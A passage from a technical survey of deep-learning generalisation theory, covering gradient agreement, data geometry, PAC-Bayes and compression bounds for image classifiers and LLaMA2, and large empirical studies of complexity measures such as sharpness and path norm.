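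Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some wrong labels. The error is then at most of the order of W times the share of wrong labels. For the network above, this bound is informative only when fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, a lower rate than in most medical datasets. They acknowledge that running the random learner is infeasible. Their theorem applies to practice only if gradient descent behaves roughly like a random choice among perfect fits, but the results on learning rates show that gradient descent has its own biases.

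### Agreement between examples

A network trained on random labels can have the same optimiser and architecture as one trained on true labels, so an explanation of why only the second generalises has to involve the data. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, examine how training examples interact during a step of gradient descent. Each example has its own gradient, which determines the parameter change that would reduce its loss fastest, and gradient descent follows the average of these gradients. The average is large when many examples' gradients point in similar directions and small when they all point in different ones. The fastest parameter changes during training are therefore those that help many examples at once, and removing any one example hardly affects them. A learning method generalises well when its result depends little on any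 single example.

They illustrate this with a linear model that has six features and learns from four examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own, and all of them share the sixth, which always predicts the answer. The gradient for the shared feature is four times as large as for any individual one, so training from zero brings the shared coefficient to 0.8 and the individual ones to 0.2. On a new example whose true answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is missing. The model fits all four training examples with coefficients of 1 on their individual features, and predicts 0 for the new one. The two runs have the same number of examples and parameters, and both reach zero training error. The memorising coefficients would also have fitted the real dataset perfectly, but gradient descent reached a different solution.

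Replacing the average gradient with the median makes the mechanism clearer. In the real dataset, the median is zero for every individual feature, so the model learns only the shared feature and predicts −1 exactly. In the random dataset, all the medians are zero and the model learns nothing. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that their measure of agreement also differs greatly between real and random data in several common vision networks. They also report that methods that suppress weakly supported changes reduce memorisation in those networks.

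The properties of the minimum where training ends can't fully explain generalisation. A network that stops early usually has a smaller generalisation gap, and one that takes no steps has none.

The account is weaker as a forecast because gradients depend on the architecture and current parameters as well as the data, so one has to start training to find out whether they agree. The simple version also assumes that all examples have gradients of similar size. Examples the network has already fitted have almost no gradient, so the rest dominate the average. Chatterjee and Zielinski use this to explain overfitting late in training.

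### The shape of the data

Liang and colleagues connect flat minima to the geometry of the data, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero on the other. If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a boundary can cut off a small cap that contains a single training example. The unit can then fit that example's label without affecting the others, and because it outputs zero for nearly all the data, it adds very little to the sharpness. Limiting sharpness therefore doesn't prevent memorising. If the inputs lie along a few straight lines, most boundaries have many examples on each side, and a unit with large weights adds a lot to the sharpness, so training has to rely on units that help fit many examples.

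Liang and colleagues tested this with 50-dimensional inputs and labels containing noise of variance 1. They measured the squared error between the network's predictions on the training inputs and the noise-free values. The error was 1.02 when the inputs lay on a sphere, so the network had fitted practically all the noise, but only 0.07 when they lay on 20 lines. On the sphere, most hidden units responded to fewer than 10% of the examples, whereas on the lines many responded to between 10% and 40%. Results on real images were closer to those on the lines. Given 30,000 inputs and the same rule for generating labels, a network quickly memorised the noise when the inputs were random, but resisted memorising it for tens of thousands of steps when they were MNIST digits. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit noise images sooner than photographs.

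The accompanying theorem bounds the generalisation gap for inputs spread over a few flat pieces of dimension m. With n training examples, the bound shrinks like n<sup>−1/(2m+4)</sup>, so the rate depends on the dimension of the pieces and not on the number of pixels. The rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples for lines and about 17 million times as many for ten-dimensional pieces. Real images lie only approximately on such pieces. Liang and colleagues have no general measure of how easy a structured dataset is to memorise, and extending the theory to deep networks is difficult because each layer reshapes the data for the next.

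### The signal channel and the reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to combine the optimiser, the architecture and the data in one description. Their main tool is the tangent kernel, which for any two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all the parameters. It measures how much a small training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. The kernel barely changes during training in the very wide networks that behave like linear models, but it changes a great deal in ordinary networks, so the theory adds up its effects over the whole run.

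Training can change the network's outputs on the training set only in some combinations. Litman and Guo call the combinations along which training reduced the loss the signal channel, and those along which it never did the reservoir. Suppose two patients have identical X-rays and a true lung capacity of 6 litres, but the hospital recorded 5 for one and 7 for the other. Any model predicts the same value for both, and training on squared error moves it to 6. The average of the two recorded values is in the signal channel, and the difference is in the reservoir. The recording errors remain as training error and don't affect predictions for other patients. If the hospital had recorded 7 for both, the error would be in the signal channel, and the prediction for similar patients would be a litre too high.

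Training affects predictions on new inputs only by changing the parameters, so an error that never changes the parameters can't affect predictions on any test set. This holds however much the kernel changes.

The reservoir helps explain perfect fits less than it first seems. Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise in the reservoir. But error in the reservoir remains as training error, as it does for the two patients, so a network that has fitted every label exactly has none there, and all of the noise has passed through the signal channel. In the special case where the kernel stays fixed, the harm from this noise depends on a sum over eigenvalues much like the one in linear regression.

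The argument about noise in the signal channel relies on the randomness of batches. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random fluctuations between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of time. Training 100 times longer therefore multiplies the pattern's effect by 100 and the fluctuations' effect by 10. Noise that the network meets repeatedly in a finite training set also causes a steady push, but one about √n times smaller than that of a real pattern. This estimate assumes that replacing two training examples hardly changes the gradients, which may well be false for a network that is memorising individual examples.

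The theory leads to a training rule that tests this mechanism. A parameter changes only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the gradient's variance between examples divided by b − 1. Like the work of Chatterjee and Zielinski, this requires examples to agree. On modular division, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps with the rule and 29,450 without it. Litman and Guo also trained a small language model on pairs of answers ranked by preference, with 30% of the rankings reversed. The rule raised its accuracy on clean pairs from 56.6% to 64.1%.

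### What the theory needs from a training run

Litman and Guo prove that for squared error, a fixed linear formula converts the changes in a network's outputs on the training set into the changes on a test set. In their experiment, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the actual changes on test inputs, with a relative error of 0.165. The tangent kernel had moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size, so the network was far from behaving like a linear model.

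The correlation is impressive, but the formula can't forecast a run. Building it requires the tangent kernel throughout training, both between all pairs of training examples and between the test inputs and the training examples. For a network with one output and 50,000 X-rays, the kernel between training examples alone has 2.5 billion entries at every stage. A different random start or learning rate also changes the formula. The result confirms that the theory correctly describes a run that has already happened.

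A network's outputs on the training set do not by themselves determine its prediction for a new image. Litman and Guo show this by adding to any trained network a term that is zero at and around every training image but not at some new image, and whose size depends on the parameters. The altered network trains identically, with the same loss at every step, but gives a different prediction for the new image. To exclude such cases, one has to assume that the network's output varies smoothly between images. Their bound based on smoothness is useful only when the data have few underlying dimensions compared with the degree of smoothness.

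Telling harmful noise from harmless noise also requires knowing which part of each label is noise, which a hospital with one radiologist's reading per X-ray does not know. The training rule avoids this problem by using each example in a batch as a test case for the others. If the network has not seen the batch before, this gives an unbiased estimate of how much a single small step improves performance on new data. This condition fails from the second pass through the training set onwards.

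## Guarantees computed from a trained model, and what they explain

A generalisation bound puts a number on how wrong a particular network could be, which explanations of why training picks good fits do not. For a small network trained on 50,000 X-rays, the parameter-counting bound allowed a gap of 1,490 percentage points between training error and true error. That bound relies on uniform convergence, which requires training error to be close to true error for every model in the class at once. Better bounds exist, but they drop this requirement.

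### Why uniform convergence fails

Models that fit noisy training labels exactly cannot meet that requirement. If 10% of labels are unpredictably wrong, the gap of an exact fit is at least ten points, however many X-rays there are. Any valid bound on the gap must therefore stay at ten points or more, whereas uniform convergence requires it to shrink towards zero as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such bounds vacuous for this reason. That is a little strong, since the hospital would still learn a great deal from a bound that settled at eleven points.

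Narrowing the class to the models that training produces from data of this kind may not be enough to defend the classical theory. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that uniform convergence can still fail completely, even without label noise.

Their construction uses a linear classifier with one informative feature and many noisy ones. Suppose each of 100 patients has a label of +1 or −1, one feature equal to the label, and 10,000 features of random noise, each with variance 0.02. One patient's noise features have a squared length of about 200, and those of different patients are nearly perpendicular. To get the classifier's weights, multiply each patient's feature list by that patient's label and add up the results. A single gradient step from zero gives the same weights, up to scale. For a new patient, the informative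 feature adds 100 to the score for the right answer, while the noise features shift the score up or down with a standard deviation of about 20. A wrong answer needs a shift of five standard deviations, so the true error is below one in a million.

Suppose we flip the sign of every noise feature in the training set and leave the labels and the informative feature unchanged. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so this mirrored dataset was exactly as probable as the original. But the weights contain each patient's own noise, which added 200 to that patient's score and now subtracts 200. Each score falls to about −100, so the classifier gets all 100 mirrored patients wrong.

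A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every classifier in the restricted class, on almost every dataset the hospital might draw. For nearly any such dataset, the class includes the classifier trained on the dataset's mirror image, which gets every patient in the dataset wrong and almost every new patient right. The best uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 100 percentage points, even though the trained classifiers are nearly perfect. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that some published bounds for deep networks grew as the training set grew.

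Classical stability also has limits. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) compares two training runs that differ in a single example. Suppose each step multiplies the difference between the two models by at most a, then adds at most b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.01, the difference never exceeds 0.1, and a small difference guarantees a small expected generalisation gap. With a = 1, the difference could reach 10 after 1,000 steps.

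Katende also proves that some models that overfit benignly cannot satisfy any useful condition of this kind, because they fit their training data exactly. If the hospital changes one patient's recorded lung capacity from 5 litres to 7 and retrains to an exact fit, the prediction for that patient has to change by 2 litres, however little the other predictions change.

### Giving some models more credit in advance

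The bounds that do work for large networks keep the proof of the counting bound but change how it treats individual models. The counting bound divides the acceptable risk of failure, δ, equally among all models in the class. One can instead divide it unequally, according to a prior P(h), a list of weights over models that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h then satisfies

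$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of training examples. In the proof that Wilson gives, Hoeffding's inequality holds each model's chance of failure to P(h)δ. The chance that the bound fails for any model at all is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ.

The class can be enormous, because the bound depends on the prior weight of the chosen model and not on the number of models. With 50,000 X-rays and δ = 0.05, a model with a prior weight of one in a million has a gap of at most 1.3 points. If every model has the same weight, this becomes the counting bound. The bound holds for any prior chosen without looking at the training data. A prior that favours the wrong models only makes the bound looser.

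PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from the prior. Suppose the prior for a parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well for any value between 0.25 and 0.5. Specifying that range takes three bits, while specifying an exact 32-bit value takes 32. Flat minima allow wide ranges like this one, so they give tighter bounds. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on real MNIST labels. The bounds were vacuous for random labels, which is correct because a network can't learn to predict random labels on new data.

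### Compressed size as a prior

One convenient prior gives higher probability to models that can be stored in smaller files. C tosses of a fair coin produce a particular file of C bits with probability 2<sup>−C</sup>, so prior probabilities of roughly this size can sum to at most 1, as required. Wilson therefore replaces ln(1/P(h)) with C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for encoding the file's length.

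A model that compresses to 1,000 bytes has C = 8,000. The two terms are 5,545 and 18, and ln(1/0.05) adds 3, for a total of 5,566. With 50,000 X-rays, dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of at most 0.24. With 1,000 X-rays, a common size in medical imaging, the bound is 1.7, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The table gives the bound, in percentage points, for other sizes.

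| Compressed size of the model | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 53 | 17 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 bytes | 167 | 53 | 24 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 bytes | 527 | 167 | 74 | 17 |

With 1,000 images, the bound on the gap falls below 100 points only if the model fits into about 357 bytes, the size of a few lines of text.

A network with millions of parameters can fit into a small file if training changes it in only a few directions. For example, training can start from random parameters and learn only how far to move along each of 2,000 random directions in parameter space. A short random seed reproduces the starting point and the directions, so the file needs only the seed and the 2,000 distances. At four bits each, the distances take up 1,000 bytes, however many parameters the network has. The bound must use the compressed network's training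 error, so compressing too much worsens the bound by raising that error.

The compressed size depends on the labels, unlike a parameter count. If a network has memorised coin-toss labels for 50,000 X-rays, anyone with the images could recover all the labels from the network's file, so the file must be about 50,000 bits, or 6,250 bytes. The bound is then at least 59 percentage points, which is consistent with the true error of 50%.

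The same formula gives a loose bound for a network that exactly fits partly noisy labels. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, recording which ones takes about 0.47 bits per X-ray. An exact fit to 50,000 X-rays therefore needs at least 23,450 bits, and its bound cannot be lower than 40 points, although its true error may be close to 10%. More data do not help, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of X-rays. Sharper versions of the formula lower this minimum but do not remove it. A 1,000-byte model that ignored the wrong labels would have a training error of 10% and a total bound of 34%, which would fall towards 10% with more data. The bound can therefore explain why a network that could have memorised noise predicts well on clean labels, but it does not explain well why networks that have memorised noise still predict well.

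### Bounds for image classifiers and language models

Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi, Finzi and others that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The corresponding bound for MobileViT, a compact vision network, is 40.9% on ImageNet, where guessing would give an error of 99.9%. Bounds this tight generally come from using part of the training data to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest. This is legitimate, but it makes the bounds more like a test on held-out images, and they explain less about why training on the first part worked.

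Language models have far more data, but earlier bounds counted each document as one example and were non-vacuous only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Tokens in a document are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. But given the preceding text, the difference between a model's loss on the next token and its expected loss averages zero. Azuma's inequality covers sums of such differences and gives a bound of the same form.

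They applied it to Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at about two bits per parameter, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives upper bounds on how often the next token differs from the model's top choice, and on how often it falls outside the model's top 100 choices.

| Model | Parameters | Top choice wrong, at most (%) | Outside top 100, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 47.50 | 12.56 |
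| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 47.85 | 14.44 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 58.26 | 25.04 |
| Guessing | – | 99.99 | 99.68 |

The largest model has 70 billion parameters at two bits each, or 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula adds about 20 points to the bound for a model of that size, compared with about 6 for the smallest model. The largest model fits the text better, but not by enough to make up the difference.

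Lotfi and colleagues checked that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies. On a different dataset, the bound for a small GPT-2 model was 7.6 bits per token, while the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from the last few using stored counts, was 10.5. They also compressed small models trained on number sequences. As compression increased, the models lost the ability to reproduce random sequences much faster than sequences generated by a rule. This supports the idea that regular patterns take fewer bits to store than memorised facts.

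The guarantee covers new next tokens after contexts in the dataset, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative, since many different tokens can plausibly follow most contexts. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and it correlated at 97.9% with the models' accuracy on other tasks. But the dataset has about 17 tokens for every parameter of LLaMA2-70B. The model is therefore not overparameterised relative to the dataset, and its bound does little to explain why networks with more parameters than examples generalise.

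### Bounds for networks nobody has compressed

A bound for a compressed network does not automatically apply to the original. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the original network's error using a second, simpler model that has its own tight guarantee. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the simple model is also wrong or the two disagree. The original's error is therefore at most the simple model's error plus the rate of disagreement, and measuring disagreement requires no labels.

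Suppose a hospital has a simple model whose error is at most 15%, and this model disagrees with the full network on 4% of 5,000 unlabelled X-rays not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.7 percentage points for the limited sample, so the full network's error is at most 20.7%. The bounds on the simple model's error and on the disagreement rate each have a 5% risk of failure, which leaves 90% confidence overall.

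The simple model could be a compressed network or one that depends on only a few training examples. Bazinet and colleagues use a theorem which implies that if 500 of 50,000 X-rays completely determine a model, its true error is at most about 17 percentage points above its error on the other 49,500. They tested the method on image and text networks, including a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and report much tighter bounds than other computable methods give for unmodified networks. But this kind of guarantee explains only part of the original network's success, because it shows that the network mostly agrees with a simple model but not why training produced such a network.

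In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) compute a bound more directly. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and add a term based on the counts to the training error. For 30 standard ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, they report bounds well below 100%. For one ResNet50, the training error is 13.1%, the test error is 23.9%, and the bound is 39.6% to 49.8%, depending on how they draw the regions. They say the bound becomes vacuous below roughly 10,000 examples.

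These numbers are not reliable guarantees. The added term depends on the images and the regions but not on the network, so with randomly drawn regions it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network got 4.8% of its training images wrong after training on random ImageNet labels. The formula would put its true error at 41.5% at most, but the true error of any model on random labels is 99.9%. The proof seems to go wrong by treating the training images as a fresh sample, even though the network was fitted to them.

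### Why these bounds are not forecasts

To compute a compression bound, a hospital has to train the network, compress it, measure the compressed network's training error, and put that error, the compressed size and the number of X-rays into the formula. Two hospitals could train the same architecture on 50,000 X-rays each and get bounds of 24 and 59 percentage points on the gap between training and test error. This could happen if the first had careful labels and a network that compressed to 1,000 bytes, while the second had labels little better than coin tosses and a network that compressed less. Neither could have calculated its bound from the number of images and parameters alone, because the compressed size depends on what the network learned.

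For a hospital with a trained model, a held-out test is usually the better way to estimate its error. With 1,000 labelled X-rays that played no part in training, the true error is at most 3.9 points above the measured one, with 95% probability. The compression bound for a 1,000-byte model trained on 1,000 X-rays allows a gap of 167 points. Held-out testing uses labelled images that could have gone into training, which is a real drawback for a small hospital, but at this scale the compression bound is too loose to replace it. Both methods also assume that future X-rays come from the same population as the hospital's own. Computed bounds are therefore mainly useful for testing explanations of generalisation.

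### Has old theory already solved the puzzle?

Wilson thinks it largely has. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out others. The penalised fifteenth-degree polynomial has such a preference, while a plain quadratic is a hard restriction. Wilson cites work on networks for molecules, whose properties do not change when the molecule rotates. Networks with a soft preference for this symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data were only approximately symmetric. On this view, a large network is a flexible class with a soft preference for solutions that compress well, and the bound with a prior guarantees that such solutions generalise.

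Wilson adds that larger networks can have a stronger preference of this kind. As a network grows, flat solutions make up a larger share of the solutions that fit the data well, so training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions also compress better. Some bounds for image classifiers therefore get tighter as parameters increase, although the LLaMA2 bounds got looser. Wilson calls the reason for the stronger preference "a fascinating open question".

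Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that accounts like this leave an explanatory gap. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models. In the newer accounts, training leads to a simple model within a complex class, where "simple" means smooth, low in norm or short to describe. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that such a property of a single model makes it generalise, although calling the model simple makes this sound like an application of Occam's razor.

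The compression bound looks like exactly that theorem. Their reply is that the bound is tight only if the models that fit the data also have high prior weight, which is an assumption about the problem. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a model. A file format could give a one-bit name to an extremely complicated network. If that network happened to fit 50,000 X-rays, the bound would guarantee its generalisation as strongly as a straight line's. The guarantee comes from choosing the format before seeing the data, and from only a few models being able to have short names.

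Wilson addresses the problem of language by arguing that a translator between two programming languages takes up at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This argument is persuasive for language models but not for models trained on much smaller hospital datasets. With 50,000 X-rays, a 1,000-byte translator raises the bound for a 1,000-byte model from 24 to 33 percentage points, and a 10,000-byte translator would raise it to about 78.

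Wilson establishes that a huge number of parameters does not rule out a guarantee, and that the theorem behind the guarantee is older than modern deep learning. The theorem assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one population. But it cannot explain why a network that compresses to a short file should fit real photographs or X-rays so well, or why gradient descent should find such a network. Sterkenburg and colleagues correctly identify these as the unanswered questions, and calling a network "simple" does not answer them. Their objection doesn't weaken the bounds as guarantees for particular trained models.

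They consider several ways to close the gap. The world itself might be simple, but they think this is too broad to explain much. The way people collect and standardise data might create simple patterns, or images might have statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting. They credit this last idea to Batterman and Woodward. It is the easiest to test, but an explanation based on image statistics would not necessarily apply to other kinds of data.

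In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of explanation, a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would predict averages, such as a network's typical test error, instead of guaranteeing a limit that the error almost never exceeds. They think this is feasible because researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every parameter and gradient, though it is difficult because so many of them interact. As evidence that the theory is emerging, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite width, and regularities such as the rise of sharpness to about 2 divided by the learning rate.

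Average-case predictions have already worked in linear regression, where the statistical-physics formula distinguished between two hypothetical datasets with equal numbers of patients and features. Such a formula could in principle make predictions before any model is trained, because it needs only the statistics of the data. For deep networks, the work Simon and colleagues describe is still a research programme, and they acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday training.

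## Studies of thousands of networks: can any measured quantity predict the gap?

Besides proving guarantees, researchers can test explanations of generalisation by training thousands of networks, measuring each one's generalisation gap on held-out images, and looking for another quantity that rises and falls with the gap. Such a quantity, called a complexity measure, may be as simple as the number of parameters or may depend on the trained weights, as sharpness does, but its calculation cannot use the test images. With a reliable measure, a hospital with few X-rays could train a network on all of them and still judge how well it generalises.

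### Ranking more than 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser. Three values of each give 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations. They trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it again on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

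Each network trained until its training loss reached about 0.01. If the networks had all trained for the same number of epochs, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap. By the end of training, almost all the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, but their gaps varied widely.

To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. For example, if three networks have gaps of 10, 14 and 20 points and their values on a measure are 5, 3 and 8, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the score is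 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

A measure can score well just by reflecting a hyperparameter that researchers already know. Deeper networks had much smaller gaps in these experiments, so Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would score 0.362 over all pairs of networks. They therefore added a controlled score. For each of the seven hyperparameters, they calculated the rank correlation using only networks that differ in that hyperparameter alone, then averaged the seven results. A depth-only measure can score at most 1 for depth and about zero for the other six, so its controlled score cannot be much above 1/7, or 0.14, and the actual figure was 0.11.

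### Parameter count, norms and sharpness

The table gives scores on CIFAR-10. The last row is a benchmark: the true gap plus a random error of about two percentage points.

| Measure | Networks differing only in depth | Networks differing only in dropout | All pairs | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
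| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with random error | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The scores for parameter count are negative, so networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps. All the CIFAR-10 networks had the same training images, so ranking them by images per parameter reverses their ranking by parameter count. A rule that recommends more images per parameter would have tended to favour the networks with larger gaps. Five of the hyperparameters don't change the parameter count, so it can't predict their effect on the gap.

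A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Some bounds multiply these norms across layers, and the product usually grows with depth, whereas the gap shrank as networks got deeper. A measure with a strongly negative score could still be used by reversing its ranking, but the result contradicts the theory behind the measure. The norms also did badly when only dropout varied. More dropout usually narrowed the gap, but it also seems to have made the weights larger. The path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and sums the products, did better.

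The best measure was a form of sharpness, which records how far the weights can move in the worst direction, in proportion to their sizes, before training error exceeds 10%. Its controlled score was higher than the benchmark's. But over all pairs it scored 0.484, which means it ordered about 74% of them correctly, compared with 86% for the benchmark and 50% for guessing. The variation in gradients between batches at the end of training was also a promising measure, with a positive score for every hyperparameter. This fits Chatterjee and Zielinski's argument that networks generalise when the gradients of their training examples align.

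These scores are correlations, and the controlled score only partly rules out a common cause. For example, changing the learning rate can alter both the sharpness and the gap without one causing the other. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards finding causes. The scores also depend on which networks the study trained, so a different choice of hyperparameters could change the ranking of the measures. It used fairly small convolutional networks on two sets of tiny photographs, and left out data augmentation because many networks could not reach the target loss with it.

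### A competition with hidden networks

Researchers can tune a measure to suit particular networks if they know it will be tested on those networks. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, tried to prevent this with a contest at a leading machine learning conference. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned a number that was supposed to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers ran the code on networks that the entrants could not see. *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) gives the contest's aim as "robust and general complexity measures".

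All the networks fitted their training data closely. The organisers still found that two networks with the same architecture and regularisers, both with 100% training accuracy, could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy if they were trained with a different optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much an entry helped predict which of two networks had the larger gap, beyond what the hyperparameters already predicted. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. One was how tightly images of the same class cluster inside the network, compared with the distance between classes. The other was how often the network misclassified a blend of two training images from the same class. The network was likely to misclassify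 the blend if it had memorised a wrong label for one of the images.

On the four final tasks, the winning entry scored 43.99 for photographs of flowers, 12.59 for pets, 9.24 for clothing and 25.86 for CIFAR-10. It scored 0.00 on a practice task that also used CIFAR-10 but with a different type of convolutional network. The VC dimension scored 0.00 on both practice tasks, as expected, because it depends only on the architecture. A sharpness measure scored 1.77 and 15.85.

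Natekar and Sharma used knowledge of the CIFAR-10 practice task to choose a layer that suited its networks, which raised the clustering measure's score from 1.76 to 25.22. Someone comparing many similar networks whose gaps are already known could realistically do the same, but a hospital with one new network would not know which layer to choose.

Mouton (2024) later improved on the winner in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, which studies margins, the distances from images to the network's decision boundary. Ordinary margins predicted the gap in some settings but not others. Searching for the boundary only along directions in which the real images vary gave better predictions, and this version outperformed other current measures on the competition's networks. Mouton also describes cases in which it fails.

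### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged measures by their worst setting, because a good average can hide a complete failure. A measure that is always right in 19 settings and always wrong in the twentieth is right 95% of the time, but it would mislead anyone working in the twentieth.

The researchers trained 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. The training sets had 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. They compared groups of networks that differed in one of these settings, and discarded comparisons in which the gaps were too close to tell apart. This gave about 1.6 million rankings across 24 measures. Each measure had at least one setting in which it predicted the wrong direction of change every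 time.

One of the 24 measures was the square root of the ratio of parameters to training images, the ratio behind the usual rules of thumb. It has the same value for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however much they differ in difficulty. The effect of width was hard to predict with any measure. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count, but it changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons were clear enough to use.

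Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training images, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided each measure by the size of the training set. As Nagarajan and Kolter had found for some bounds, some measures based on weight norms still rose with more data, mostly in small, shallow networks. Even the better sharpness measures reliably predicted the effect of only certain changes in depth. One did well when networks grew from three blocks of layers to four but failed completely when they grew from four to five.

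Requiring success in every setting is a severe test, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that any useful theory has a limited scope. A measure can also predict the gap well without causing it. In a linear classifier that maximises the margin, the size of the coefficients can indicate how well it will generalise, because training produces larger coefficients when the classes are harder to separate. But rescaling the coefficients after training does not change the classifier's predictions. Such a measure is useful as long as the link between the data and the coefficients holds, so researchers need to find out where it breaks.

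They also tried to predict the size of the gap as well as the ranking. For each measure, they fitted a straight line from its values to the observed gaps. Many lines had smaller worst-case errors than a constant guess. But they fitted the lines using the true gaps of the same networks, which a hospital does not have.

### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, meaning that a change in training that hardly affects test error can greatly change a measure's value. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When they switched to the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it dropped to about 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. At a tenth of that learning rate, it started between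 100,000 and a million and fell ten-thousandfold as the training set grew. The test error curves were similar throughout.

In another experiment they corrupted more and more of the labels, which raises the test error. Whether the path norm rose or fell as corruption increased reversed when they changed Adam's learning rate tenfold. A researcher could have found evidence for or against the path norm as a predictor, depending on which learning rate they chose.

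Part of the reason is that different weights can compute the same function, as with Dinh and colleagues' rescaling. Zhang and Louis prove that, for some networks, two different training schedules produce identical predictions at every step while the weights in one run become far larger. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then has two different values for the same predictor.

A leading PAC-Bayes measure, which combines weight size with flatness, is less sensitive to such changes. But with the same network and settings, it gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors clearly differed and fell at different rates as the training set grew.

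Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, defend flatness but measure it differently. They calculate h/(h + λ) for each direction in parameter space, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction and λ is the strength of weight decay, and add up the results. With λ = 0.01, curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 contribute 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, for a total of 1.5. This sum is the same kind of quantity as the effective dimensionality Wilson used for double descent.

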